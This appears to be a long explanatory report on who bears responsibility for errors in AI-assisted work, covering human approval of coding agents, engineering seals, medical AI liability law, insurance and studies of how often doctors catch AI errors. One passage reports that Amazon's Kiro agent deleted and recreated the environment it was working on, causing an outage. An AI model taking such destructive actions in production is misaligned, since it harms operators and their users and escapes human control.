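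Only 84 people rated the guidelines for infrastructure and operations, so sampling error alone could plausibly move the 86% to anywhere from the high seventies to the low nineties. At Microsoft, 8.3% of those invited responded, and at Pfizer an engineering leader passed the survey on, so the sample may over-represent people with strong views about AI. But everyone who rated these guidelines had recently worked on live systems, so they knew how such a rule would burden them.

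A developer who wants to adopt the production guideline may object only to an agent acting "on its own", and may be content for it to prepare and even carry out a change once a person has approved it. One participant wanted agents to have their own identities and access to production, as long as a human remained in control.

Another wanted "intentional human gates" enforced by governance tools rather than by instructions in a prompt. Farrag and Saber found a warning in Claude Code's documentation that a limit the user states in conversation can be lost when the software condenses earlier messages. A rule that the company sets on the code-hosting service is not lost this way.

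Developers agreed less about labelling AI's contributions. In the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, 95% considered labelling relevant, but only 81% wanted to adopt it. Those with more experience of AI were less willing (78%) than the others (86%). Some said a label helped them review code more effectively, but one participant feared that it would weaken accountability by letting people say "not my fault, AI wrote that!"

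### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an Amazon cloud service had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make a change. According to the newspaper, the agent had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, not AI, saying an engineer had broader access than intended. It said it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

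In March the same newspaper reported on a series of outages in Amazon's shopping business. Citing an internal briefing, it said junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the report, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. The public accounts therefore do not establish that AI-written code caused the outages, or that Amazon applied the approval rule as reported.

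Such a rule would be attractive because a senior engineer is more likely to know about something like the old union agreement. But it would apply only to changes that engineers identified as AI-assisted. Engineers would have a reason not to mention AI if doing so meant a day's wait, and the kernel project found that many people leave out a label even when including it has no disadvantage for them. Peer review for all production access, which Amazon said it introduced after December, avoids this problem because it applies whether or not an engineer used AI.

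### The engineer's seal

Licensed engineers work under a stricter rule than any of these. In the United States, a professional engineer generally must seal the drawings for a bridge or a large building before construction can begin. The seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number. Engineers may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The model law written by NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines this as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work.

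The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the profession's main US society, interprets the phrase strictly. It says the engineer must be actively engaged from conception to completion and must make the engineering decisions personally or direct the people who make them. Reviewing documents that somebody else has prepared, without taking part in the design, is not enough. The payroll engineer who skimmed the agent's edits would clearly fail this test. An engineer who read every line might also fail if they first became involved when the code was finished. The kernel's rule is easier to satisfy because it requires the signer to review the code and take responsibility for it, regardless of who made the design decisions.

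NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the principle to AI in its Case 24-2. In this hypothetical case, an engineer used AI-assisted drafting software to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure and gave them only a cursory review. The client then found incorrect dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the software itself. The board's opinions are advisory, and state licensing boards handle discipline.

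By this reasoning, an engineer could let an agent produce every drawing and still be in responsible charge if the engineer set the requirements, chose between designs and checked the calculations. Staying in charge becomes harder as agents work longer between interruptions, because they settle more of the design before the engineer sees any of it.

Software has no general equivalent of the engineer's seal, partly because no public office requires one. A building department can refuse a permit if the drawings have no seal, but no official inspects a payroll update before its release. Most states also exempt at least some engineers who work on their own employer's products, which would cover much commercial software. A seal would be hard to fit into software releases too, because an engineer seals drawings once, before construction, while a software team may release changes many times a day.

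Attempts to license software engineers attracted little support. NCEES introduced a professional examination in software engineering in 2013 and withdrew it after the April 2019 sitting. Only 81 candidates had taken it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had opposed licensing since 1999. It argued that licensing would give the public false assurance, because the field had no agreed body of knowledge that would make a licence a reliable sign of competence. That argument is weaker for narrow safety-critical work, such as software that controls a medical device, where there are established technical standards.

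Software engineers have no seal, so they also lack a way to refuse. A licensed engineer under pressure to approve drawings without time to study them can point out that they could lose their licence for sealing them, and the employer cannot give the job to an unlicensed colleague. If the payroll company expected two hundred approvals a day, an engineer who objected could rely only on their standing with the employer, and the company could ask someone else to approve the code.

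## When developers, hospitals and employers pay

The person who makes a mistake at work often does not pay the compensation for it. Injured people have good reason to claim against someone other than the practitioner, who may have too little money or insurance to pay them or may have done nothing wrong. They can claim against an employer for what its staff did, against a hospital for how it chose or monitored a tool, or against a developer for selling a defective product.

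### An employer's liability for its staff

Under vicarious liability, an employer must compensate people whom its employees negligently injure in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The patient in the first invented case would have to prove that the radiologist was negligent, was the hospital's employee, and was doing the hospital's work at the time. Reading a hospital scan is clearly part of the job, but employment is less certain because many American radiologists belong to independent groups that contract with hospitals. A patient can sometimes hold the hospital liable anyway by showing that it presented the radiologist as one of its own staff.

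AI makes negligence harder to prove. If a radiologist reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong, the radiologist was not negligent, so the hospital is not vicariously liable either. The difficulty grows as people do less of the work. Suppose a hospital uses software that sends scan results directly to patients, and the software tells someone with a tumour that the scan is clear. No employee was careless in reading the scan, because none read it, and software is not an employee in law. The patient would have to argue that the hospital's managers were careless in setting up the arrangement.

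But a company cannot avoid liability by treating its software as a separate person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, reasoning that a company is responsible for everything on its website. The decision does not bind other courts, but a higher court is unlikely to disagree.

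Vicarious liability matters less to the payroll company, whose customers can rely on their contracts whether or not its engineer was careless.

### A hospital's own negligence

Hospitals can also be negligent themselves. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college footballer lost part of his leg after a doctor put it in too tight a cast. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly because it had too few trained nurses at the bedside to recognise that his circulation was failing. By similar reasoning, a hospital could be negligent if it bought an AI tool without checking that the tool worked on patients like its own, or ignored signs that the tool was becoming less accurate. A claimant has to prove what a reasonable hospital would have done, that this hospital did less, and that the difference caused the injury.

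Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside medicine. In one, patients alleged that a hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. The software managed administrative functions, so they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. That can help claimants, because many states impose extra requirements on malpractice claims, such as an expert's statement at the outset.

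The hardest part with AI is establishing what a reasonable hospital would do. A hospital that hires a doctor can rely on a state licensing agency to vouch for the doctor's competence. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) points out that no such agency exists for AI, so thousands of organisations must each evaluate the same tools. Guidelines from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI could become the benchmark, and a patient's lawyer would cite them. Some hospitals cannot afford to follow them, however, and courts may take limited resources into account. This would be fair to a small hospital, but its patients might then have a weaker claim over a missed tumour than patients at a university hospital with the same injury.

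Mello and Guha advise hospitals to monitor each tool according to its risk. That risk depends on how likely the tool is to make errors, how likely someone is to catch them in time, how much harm the errors would do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. A hospital that followed this advice would monitor a tool that sets drug doses much more closely than one that drafts appointment letters, and could defend the difference in court.

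Proving causation is another obstacle. Suppose the hospital never audited the radiologist's tool, and an audit would have shown that it missed a third of small nodules near the heart. The patient would still have to show that the hospital would have finished the audit and warned its staff before the scan, and that a warned radiologist would probably have found this shadow.

### Proving that software is defective

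A claimant can sue the developer for product liability even if no doctor or hospital was careless. US law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a cracked hip implant, and seldom matters for software because copies are normally identical. For a design defect, most states require the claimant to show that a reasonable, safer alternative design existed and that the injury was foreseeable. For a warning defect, the claimant must generally show that the developer failed to disclose a risk it knew or should have known about, and that a proper warning would have prevented the injury.

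Design claims can succeed when the flaw is visible. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, one of the cases Mello and Guha studied, the software's screens led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not, and the court upheld the claim that the interface was defective. An expert can identify a confusing screen and draw a better one, but may find no such specific flaw in a neural network that misses a tumour. Claimants in the cases Mello and Guha studied struggled when they could show that software had produced an error but not how or why.

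A patient might point to a later version of the same tool as the safer alternative. Suppose the old version found 900 of 1,000 tumours in a test and the new one finds 930, including the patient's. The developer may reply that nobody could have built the new version when the hospital bought the old one, and that the new version misses 20 tumours the old one found. The patient would need evidence that the new design was feasible at the time and safer overall, and the developer holds much of that evidence.

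Claimants may also face several defendants who blame one another. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted in Medical Brief, notes that the parties may already have contracts that reallocate liability among them.

Some US courts have doubted that software is a product, because it is not tangible. In a non-medical case, one court dismissed design claims, reasoning that algorithms are not products and that liability might interfere with free speech. This reluctance may be fading. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, which a mother had sued after her teenage son's suicide. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who thinks courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their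 AI systems do. The few decisions about medical software are more mixed.

### Two defences for makers of medical products

Under the learned intermediary rule, which most US states follow, the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who can weigh the risks for a particular patient. A patient who sues for failure to warn must prove that the warning to the doctor was inadequate and that a better one would have changed what the doctor did.

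The rule suits a drug when the doctor chose it and could read its label. But an AI tool's manual may go only to the hospital department that bought the tool. If the manual disclosed the tool's weakness near the heart but nobody told the radiologist, a court would have to decide whether warning the hospital was enough. If it was, the patient's better claim would be against the hospital for failing to pass on the warning.

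When software advises patients directly, with no doctor in between, its maker should find the defence much harder to use. New Jersey's supreme court reasoned similarly in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), when it denied the usual protection to a company that had advertised a contraceptive directly to women. The defence also mainly covers warnings, so a maker that has warned every doctor can still face a claim that its design was defective.

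Federal preemption can also block design claims. In 1976 Congress barred states from setting safety requirements for medical devices if those requirements differ from federal ones or add to them. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that this bars most injury claims about devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. A jury that found such a device defective would in effect impose a different requirement. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules.

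Most AI devices reach the market through the easier route of substantial equivalence instead, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Supreme Court allowed claims about a device that took that route. Preemption will therefore protect few AI developers for now, and it does not protect software that is exempt from device regulation.

The argument for preemption is that the FDA has already weighed a device's benefits against its risks and is better placed to do so than a jury. This argument is more persuasive for a heart valve than for an AI tool, because a valve's design stays as the FDA approved it, while an AI tool can become less accurate after sale.

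### The heart-screening case in Alabama

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, a wrongful-death case, tested several kinds of claim. Justia reproduces the Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 opinion.

Joshua Sampson, aged 29, wanted to know whether he had inherited the heart defect that had killed his father. In August 2015 he went to a clinic that had licensed a screening programme from HeartWise, a Texas company. The clinic's staff ran the tests, including an electrocardiogram and a limited ultrasound of his heart, and sent the measurements to HeartWise. HeartWise employees entered them into the company's software, which marked each result as normal or abnormal. A doctor at the clinic testified that he did not believe HeartWise received the ultrasound images, and that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died.

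The report listed the ultrasound measurements as normal. A nurse practitioner reviewed it with Sampson in September and, according to his mother, agreed when he said he was healthy and could get on with his life. Sampson died less than three weeks later of an inherited heart condition.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. The trial judge ruled against her on every claim without a trial. The supreme court reversed part of that decision.

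| Claim | Against | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | the doctors and the clinic | can continue | they had never asked the judge to dismiss this claim |
| Negligence | HeartWise | fails | diagnosis was not its job, and the widow had no evidence of a mistake in the part that was |
| Fraud, over HeartWise's website | HeartWise | can continue | there was evidence that the website helped persuade Sampson to go |
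| Fraud, over a sign and brochures in the waiting room | the clinic | fails | there was no evidence that they changed what he did |

The developer, HeartWise, escaped liability partly for the reason Bettelheim gives, which is that its licence left final medical decisions to the clinic's doctors. The court relied on the licence to work out which tasks belonged to HeartWise, but it also agreed that a mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. HeartWise was responsible for entering the measurements correctly and for the accuracy of the rules that its software applied to them. The widow did not allege a mistake in either, and her expert never testified that the software should have flagged a problem. A claimant who could prove that the software's threshold for "normal" was wrong might do better, even with the same licence.

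The ruling on the doctors is also narrower than it looks. Mello and Guha describe the case against them as going to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the software's output or reached the right conclusion themselves. The supreme court revived the claim because the trial judge had dismissed it without being asked to, and did not consider whether the doctors were careless.

Developers should probably worry more about the fraud claim. HeartWise told the court that its software was like an X-ray, a tool whose results doctors must interpret. In its brochure, however, it had promised patients an assessment that "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court did not decide whether the advertising was false, but it established that a licence leaving diagnosis to the doctor will not necessarily protect a company that advertises something close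 to diagnosis.

An expert could at least have examined the set rules that HeartWise's software applied to measurements, but a neural network has no such list of rules. According to Mello and Guha, courts do not appear to distinguish AI from older software. A claimant may therefore have to identify a specific flaw in a neural network, as Sampson's widow had to with HeartWise.

### Europe's new product rules

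The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) should make such claims easier. AI and other software now count as products, and manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, according to the law firm Covington (2025). The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but this was later corrected (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). An older tool stays under the old rules unless its maker changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

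The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several rules make this easier to prove:

- If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence and, where appropriate, to put it in an understandable form.
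- If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the patient has shown that what the court is to presume is likely.

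The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* likewise describes them as rebuttable.

In the case of the missed tumour, the patient could ask for the tool's test results on small nodules. If even an expert with those results could not work out why the tool failed, that alone would no longer defeat the patient's claim. One missed tumour would probably not be enough to show that a defect was likely, since nobody is entitled to expect a tool to find every tumour. Results showing that the tool missed most nodules in one part of the lung would be much stronger evidence.

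A clause like HeartWise's would also be less useful in Europe. A developer there cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured patient, or reduce the patient's compensation by showing that a doctor was careless too. It can try to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards. It can also argue that a tool sold to assist a radiologist is safe enough if the radiologist follows the instructions.

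The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the 6,000 underpaid workers could not use it against the maker of the coding agent. According to heise online's account of the German bill, *Update for liability law*, volunteers who write open-source software outside any business are exempt. A company that sells a product containing their code is not exempt.

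Countries can still differ on whether a maker is liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. According to Reed Smith, Germany will keep the defence that excuses the maker, while Finland will continue to exclude it. In Finland, a patient harmed by the kind of unpredictable error behind Matthias's responsibility gap could therefore obtain compensation without anyone deciding who deserved blame.

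All 27 member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that about a third had published draft bills. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Of the countries with drafts, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were closest to adoption. The German law is due to take effect on 9 December, according to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*.

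Delay affects patients directly because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. Judges do, however, have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Negligence claims against hospitals and doctors will still depend on each country's own rules, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

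### How contracts move the cost

Whoever pays the patient may be able to recover the money through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses from a claim. Mello and Guha suggest that developers indemnify hospitals for errors in a model's output, and that hospitals pay for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. They think hospitals can get these terms because many developers are competing for hospitals' business and for access to patient data.

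ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* reports that contracts increasingly divide the risk by the source of the error. They also cap what the developer pays, sometimes with a higher "supercap" for high-risk uses. Suppose a patient wins $3 million from a hospital, and the developer's contract has a general cap of $500,000 and a supercap of $2 million for injuries to patients. If the error was in the model's output, the hospital recovers $2 million from the developer and pays the other $1 million itself. If the error was in how the hospital used the model, the hospital pays the full $3 million. The patient receives $3 million either way, as long as the hospital can pay.

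Dividing the cost by the source of the error requires the hospital to prove where the error came from, which may be as difficult for the hospital as for the patient. A contract that requires the developer to keep and share records of each version would help. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises buyers to negotiate for information and support for monitoring, adequate developer insurance, and a clause that cancels the disclaimers in the developer's standard terms.

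An individual doctor who accepts a tool's terms on a website cannot bargain for any of this. *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), a physician's article on KevinMD, argues that a disclaimer can make the doctor's position worse, because the doctor has agreed in writing that the judgment was theirs alone. A jury might well give that agreement little weight, since the doctor owed the patient the same care before accepting the terms. But the terms could stop the doctor from recovering anything from the vendor.

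Software companies, like doctors, are often responsible for the AI output they use, because the coding agents' terms that Farrag and Saber read leave that responsibility with the customer. Large providers, including Microsoft, promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over AI-written code if the customers meet certain conditions, but that promise doesn't cover errors in the code.

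Suppose the payroll error costs each of the 6,000 workers $50, or $300,000 in all, and the payroll company pays $40,000 a year for its coding agent. Software contracts commonly limit the provider's liability to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, the company would recover at most $40,000, even if it proved that the provider had broken the contract. It would probably recover nothing, because the terms make it responsible for checking the code.

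### What insurers exclude

Those who are liable often cannot pay without insurance, and some insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026.

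These exclusions will affect software companies more than doctors at first. Doctors carry malpractice insurance for professional mistakes, which general business policies mostly do not cover. But WR Berkley's wording was intended partly for professional liability policies, which would ordinarily cover the payroll error, and it would exclude any actual or alleged use of AI. Now that coding agents write so much software, this exclusion could remove cover for nearly every fault in a company's product, and the company might not realise it until a customer claimed.

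Insurers are cautious about AI partly because they set prices from records of past claims, and few exist for AI. A fault in one widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, whereas one doctor's mistakes seldom affect another doctor's patients. Some insurers will still cover medical AI. Doctronic, for example, has a malpractice policy.

### The AMA's proposals

Doctors' organisations want the law to move more of the cost to developers and hospitals. The AMA has argued since 2023 for limits on physicians' liability when they use AI. Its more detailed October 2026 framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they do not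 control much of how the AI is developed and deployed. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses in the framework.

In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires doctors to use a particular product that causes a harmful error, it wants that organisation to be responsible.

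The AMA's argument is strong when the doctor could not have known of the error. An AI system that sorts patients by urgency might misjudge one before any doctor sees the case. A system might also recommend a treatment that seems sensible but is based on incomplete laboratory results the doctor cannot check. Developers and hospitals are better placed than the doctor to prevent these errors.

But a doctor who used a tool with reasonable care already has a defence to a malpractice claim. The shield would make the most difference to careless doctors who used the tool as intended, such as a radiologist who spent only twenty seconds on the images. It would also benefit careful doctors by sparing them the expense and strain of defending themselves. A law that protected only doctors who had made a reasonable independent check could provide that benefit without excusing the hurried radiologist.

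Shielding doctors from liability could harm patients more than it helps doctors. If Alabama had shielded doctors this way, Sampson's widow might have lost her negligence claim against the doctors as well as her claim against HeartWise. Compulsory insurance would not have helped her, because a developer's insurer pays only when the developer is liable. The AMA's proposal would be much fairer to patients if the law also made it easier to prove a defect, as the EU's new rules do.

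Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI systems' performance, because a hospital can't easily identify flaws in an opaque system. That is reasonable for faults in the model, but a developer cannot learn that its tool missed a tumour unless the hospital reports the later diagnosis. Hospitals also have an immediate reason to resist taking on more risk. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that hospitals were deeply concerned about using AI agents in high-risk work, partly because an agent might act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

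AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, is urging the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This position also affects liability, because a patient who wants to prove that a tool had become unreliable needs the records that such monitoring would produce.

Patients' lawyers are likely to oppose a shield. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers in the United States, has campaigned for years against limits on malpractice claims and against preemption for medical devices. Its members earn fees from successful claims, so its interest in the outcome is as clear as the AMA's.

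Some legal scholars have suggested paying injured patients from a fund instead. The United States has done this for certain vaccine injuries since 1988, using a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. Patients claiming from an AI fund would not have to prove anybody was at fault or find the flaw in a neural network, though they would still have to show the AI caused their injury. However, a developer paying a flat charge would have less reason to correct its mistakes. The charge could rise with the number of injuries linked to each product, but then developers would have a reason to dispute every claim.

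## How well doctors catch AI errors

Most rules that keep a doctor in charge of AI-assisted care are based on the assumption that the doctor's review makes the result more accurate. This is true for some pairings of doctor and AI system but not others, depending on how often each is wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI system errs in a share *e* of cases. A doctor reviews every case, corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors (the catch rate), and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers. The error rate after review is:

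e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first part counts the AI errors that the doctor misses, and the second counts the new errors that the doctor introduces.

If a doctor catches 60% of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct answers, review can lower or raise the error rate, depending on how often the AI errs. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, 1,000 cases contain 100 errors. The doctor corrects 60 of them but wrongly overrides 27 of the 900 correct answers, which leaves 67 errors, or 6.7%. If the AI errs in only 2% of cases, the doctor corrects 12 of the 20 errors but wrongly overrides about 29 correct answers, so review raises the error rate from 2% to about 3.7%. Review makes no difference when the AI's error rate, *e*, equals *f*/(*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of errors the doctor catches and *f* is the share of correct answers the doctor wrongly overrides. For this doctor, that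 rate is about 4.8%.

The formula assumes that *c* and *f* stay the same whatever the AI's error rate, though doctors may become less alert as errors become rarer. It also treats all errors as equally harmful. If missing an AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, as it might when the first means a missed tumour and the second an unnecessary follow-up scan, the break-even rate is f/(10c + f), or about 0.5%. Review would then still be worthwhile with an AI that erred in 2% of cases.

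### Planted errors

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with some of the lowest catch rates. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category for about 80% of the images. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%. The categories grade how suspicious an image looks, so some of these mistakes might not have changed a patient's care. But the drop is too large to dismiss, at about 37 percentage points even among the most experienced.

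Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

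The effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than the overall effect measured in the trial. Only half of the cases contained an error, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. No group worked without AI, so the trial did not test whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

### A catch rate from an AI's own mistakes

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones AI systems make on their own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied an AI's own errors. They gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing one from CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8%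 to 82.6%.

The study's counts make it possible to work out what the doctors did with CORA's right and wrong answers.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |
| Total | 644 | 92 |

CORA was wrong in 12.5% of the 736 decisions. The doctors corrected 34% of its errors and gave a wrong final answer in 10% of the cases where CORA was right, mostly by keeping a wrong answer of their own. Their final error rate was therefore 17.4%, higher than if they had accepted all its answers. At these values of *c* and *f*, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time.

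Automation bias explains only part of the low catch rate. In 48 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, the doctor's own first answer was right, and the doctor kept it in 31 of them. In the other 44 cases, the doctor was also wrong at first, and none ended with a right answer. Doctors who never gave way to bad advice would still have caught only 52% of CORA's errors. The rest of the shortfall came from gaps in the doctors' knowledge, and doctors and the AI tended to get the same hard questions wrong.

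Doctors can miss most of an AI's errors and still do much better with it than without it. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) tested an FDA-cleared tool that looks for eight abnormalities. The tool was wrong in 12% of cases, and the 13 doctors caught only about 30% of the abnormalities it missed and corrected only about 24% of its false alarms. Yet they detected 88.5% of abnormalities with the tool, compared with 54.2% without it, and raised fewer false alarms when using it. Several of the researchers work for the tool's maker. The doctors also saw single still images instead of full examinations, which probably made reading without the tool unusually hard.

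### Doctors with AI, compared with AI alone

A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool needs to compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't. To decide whether to keep a doctor in the process, it needs to compare doctors who use the tool with the AI working alone, and the doctors often do worse.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked fifty doctors to diagnose written cases and gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4. Access made no significant difference to the doctors' scores, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only conventional resources.

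Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when they were not. One reason, according to the formula, is that a better AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly override.

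*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials that partly change this picture. In 2025, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care than doctors without it, although they took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Evidently, either doctors have become better at using AI or the tools have become easier to use well. However, doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial.

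In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 US generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each, based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor had no AI for two cases, a chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for two. Plans written with AI scored higher than those written without it, but lower than plans from leading models alone. In the chats, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate steps that the doctors left out. Adding all of its suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have raised their scores above those of both the original plans and GPT-5.4. Doctors who used the AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, so few of them questioned it at length.

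The scoring probably exaggerates the AI's lead. It rewards completeness, so doctors lose points when they leave out routine advice that seems too obvious to mention. Doctors working from written cases also lose an advantage, because they can't examine the patient or phone a colleague.

Omissions are also hard for reviewers to catch. The AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested made recommendations that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor can spot a dangerous dose by reading it, but to notice that a plan lacks an urgent blood test, the doctor has to think of the test independently.

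Specialists may catch more. In a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical AI system, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that the cardiologists identified most hallucinations and that cardiologists working with the AI made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% includes only the hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed.

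### AI as the checker in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, an AI tool built on GPT-4o reviews clinicians' work. Clinical officers, who train for three years and often treat patients without a doctor, type notes into the patient's record. The tool, AI Consult, reads the notes and offers advice, with a red alert for the most serious concerns. The clinical officer makes the final decision. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who found an infant's heart defect with the tool's help and said she would have missed it "on any other day".

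OpenAI, which supplied the model and was a partner in the research, reported that in a 2025 study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients fared better, using a randomised trial with 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear benefit to patients, though it could easily have missed a small one. However, expert reviewers judged the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes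 appropriate more often than those in the other group's.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinical officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Some clinical officers may have known something the experts didn't, such as what a patient could afford. Even so, the main problem was probably that they didn't act on good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. Warning these clinicians to be more sceptical of AI could have made their care worse.

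### What changes the catch rate

Doctors are often advised to form their own view before seeing the AI's. Doing so gives them a position to defend, and mock jurors judged a radiologist less harshly for having done it. But the dermatology doctors also answered first, and when CORA contradicted a correct answer, they abandoned it in 17 of 48 cases. Everett's trial found benefits whether doctors formed their opinion before or after seeing the AI's. The strongest reason to record a first opinion may be that it lets a hospital see how often doctors change their minds, and in which direction.

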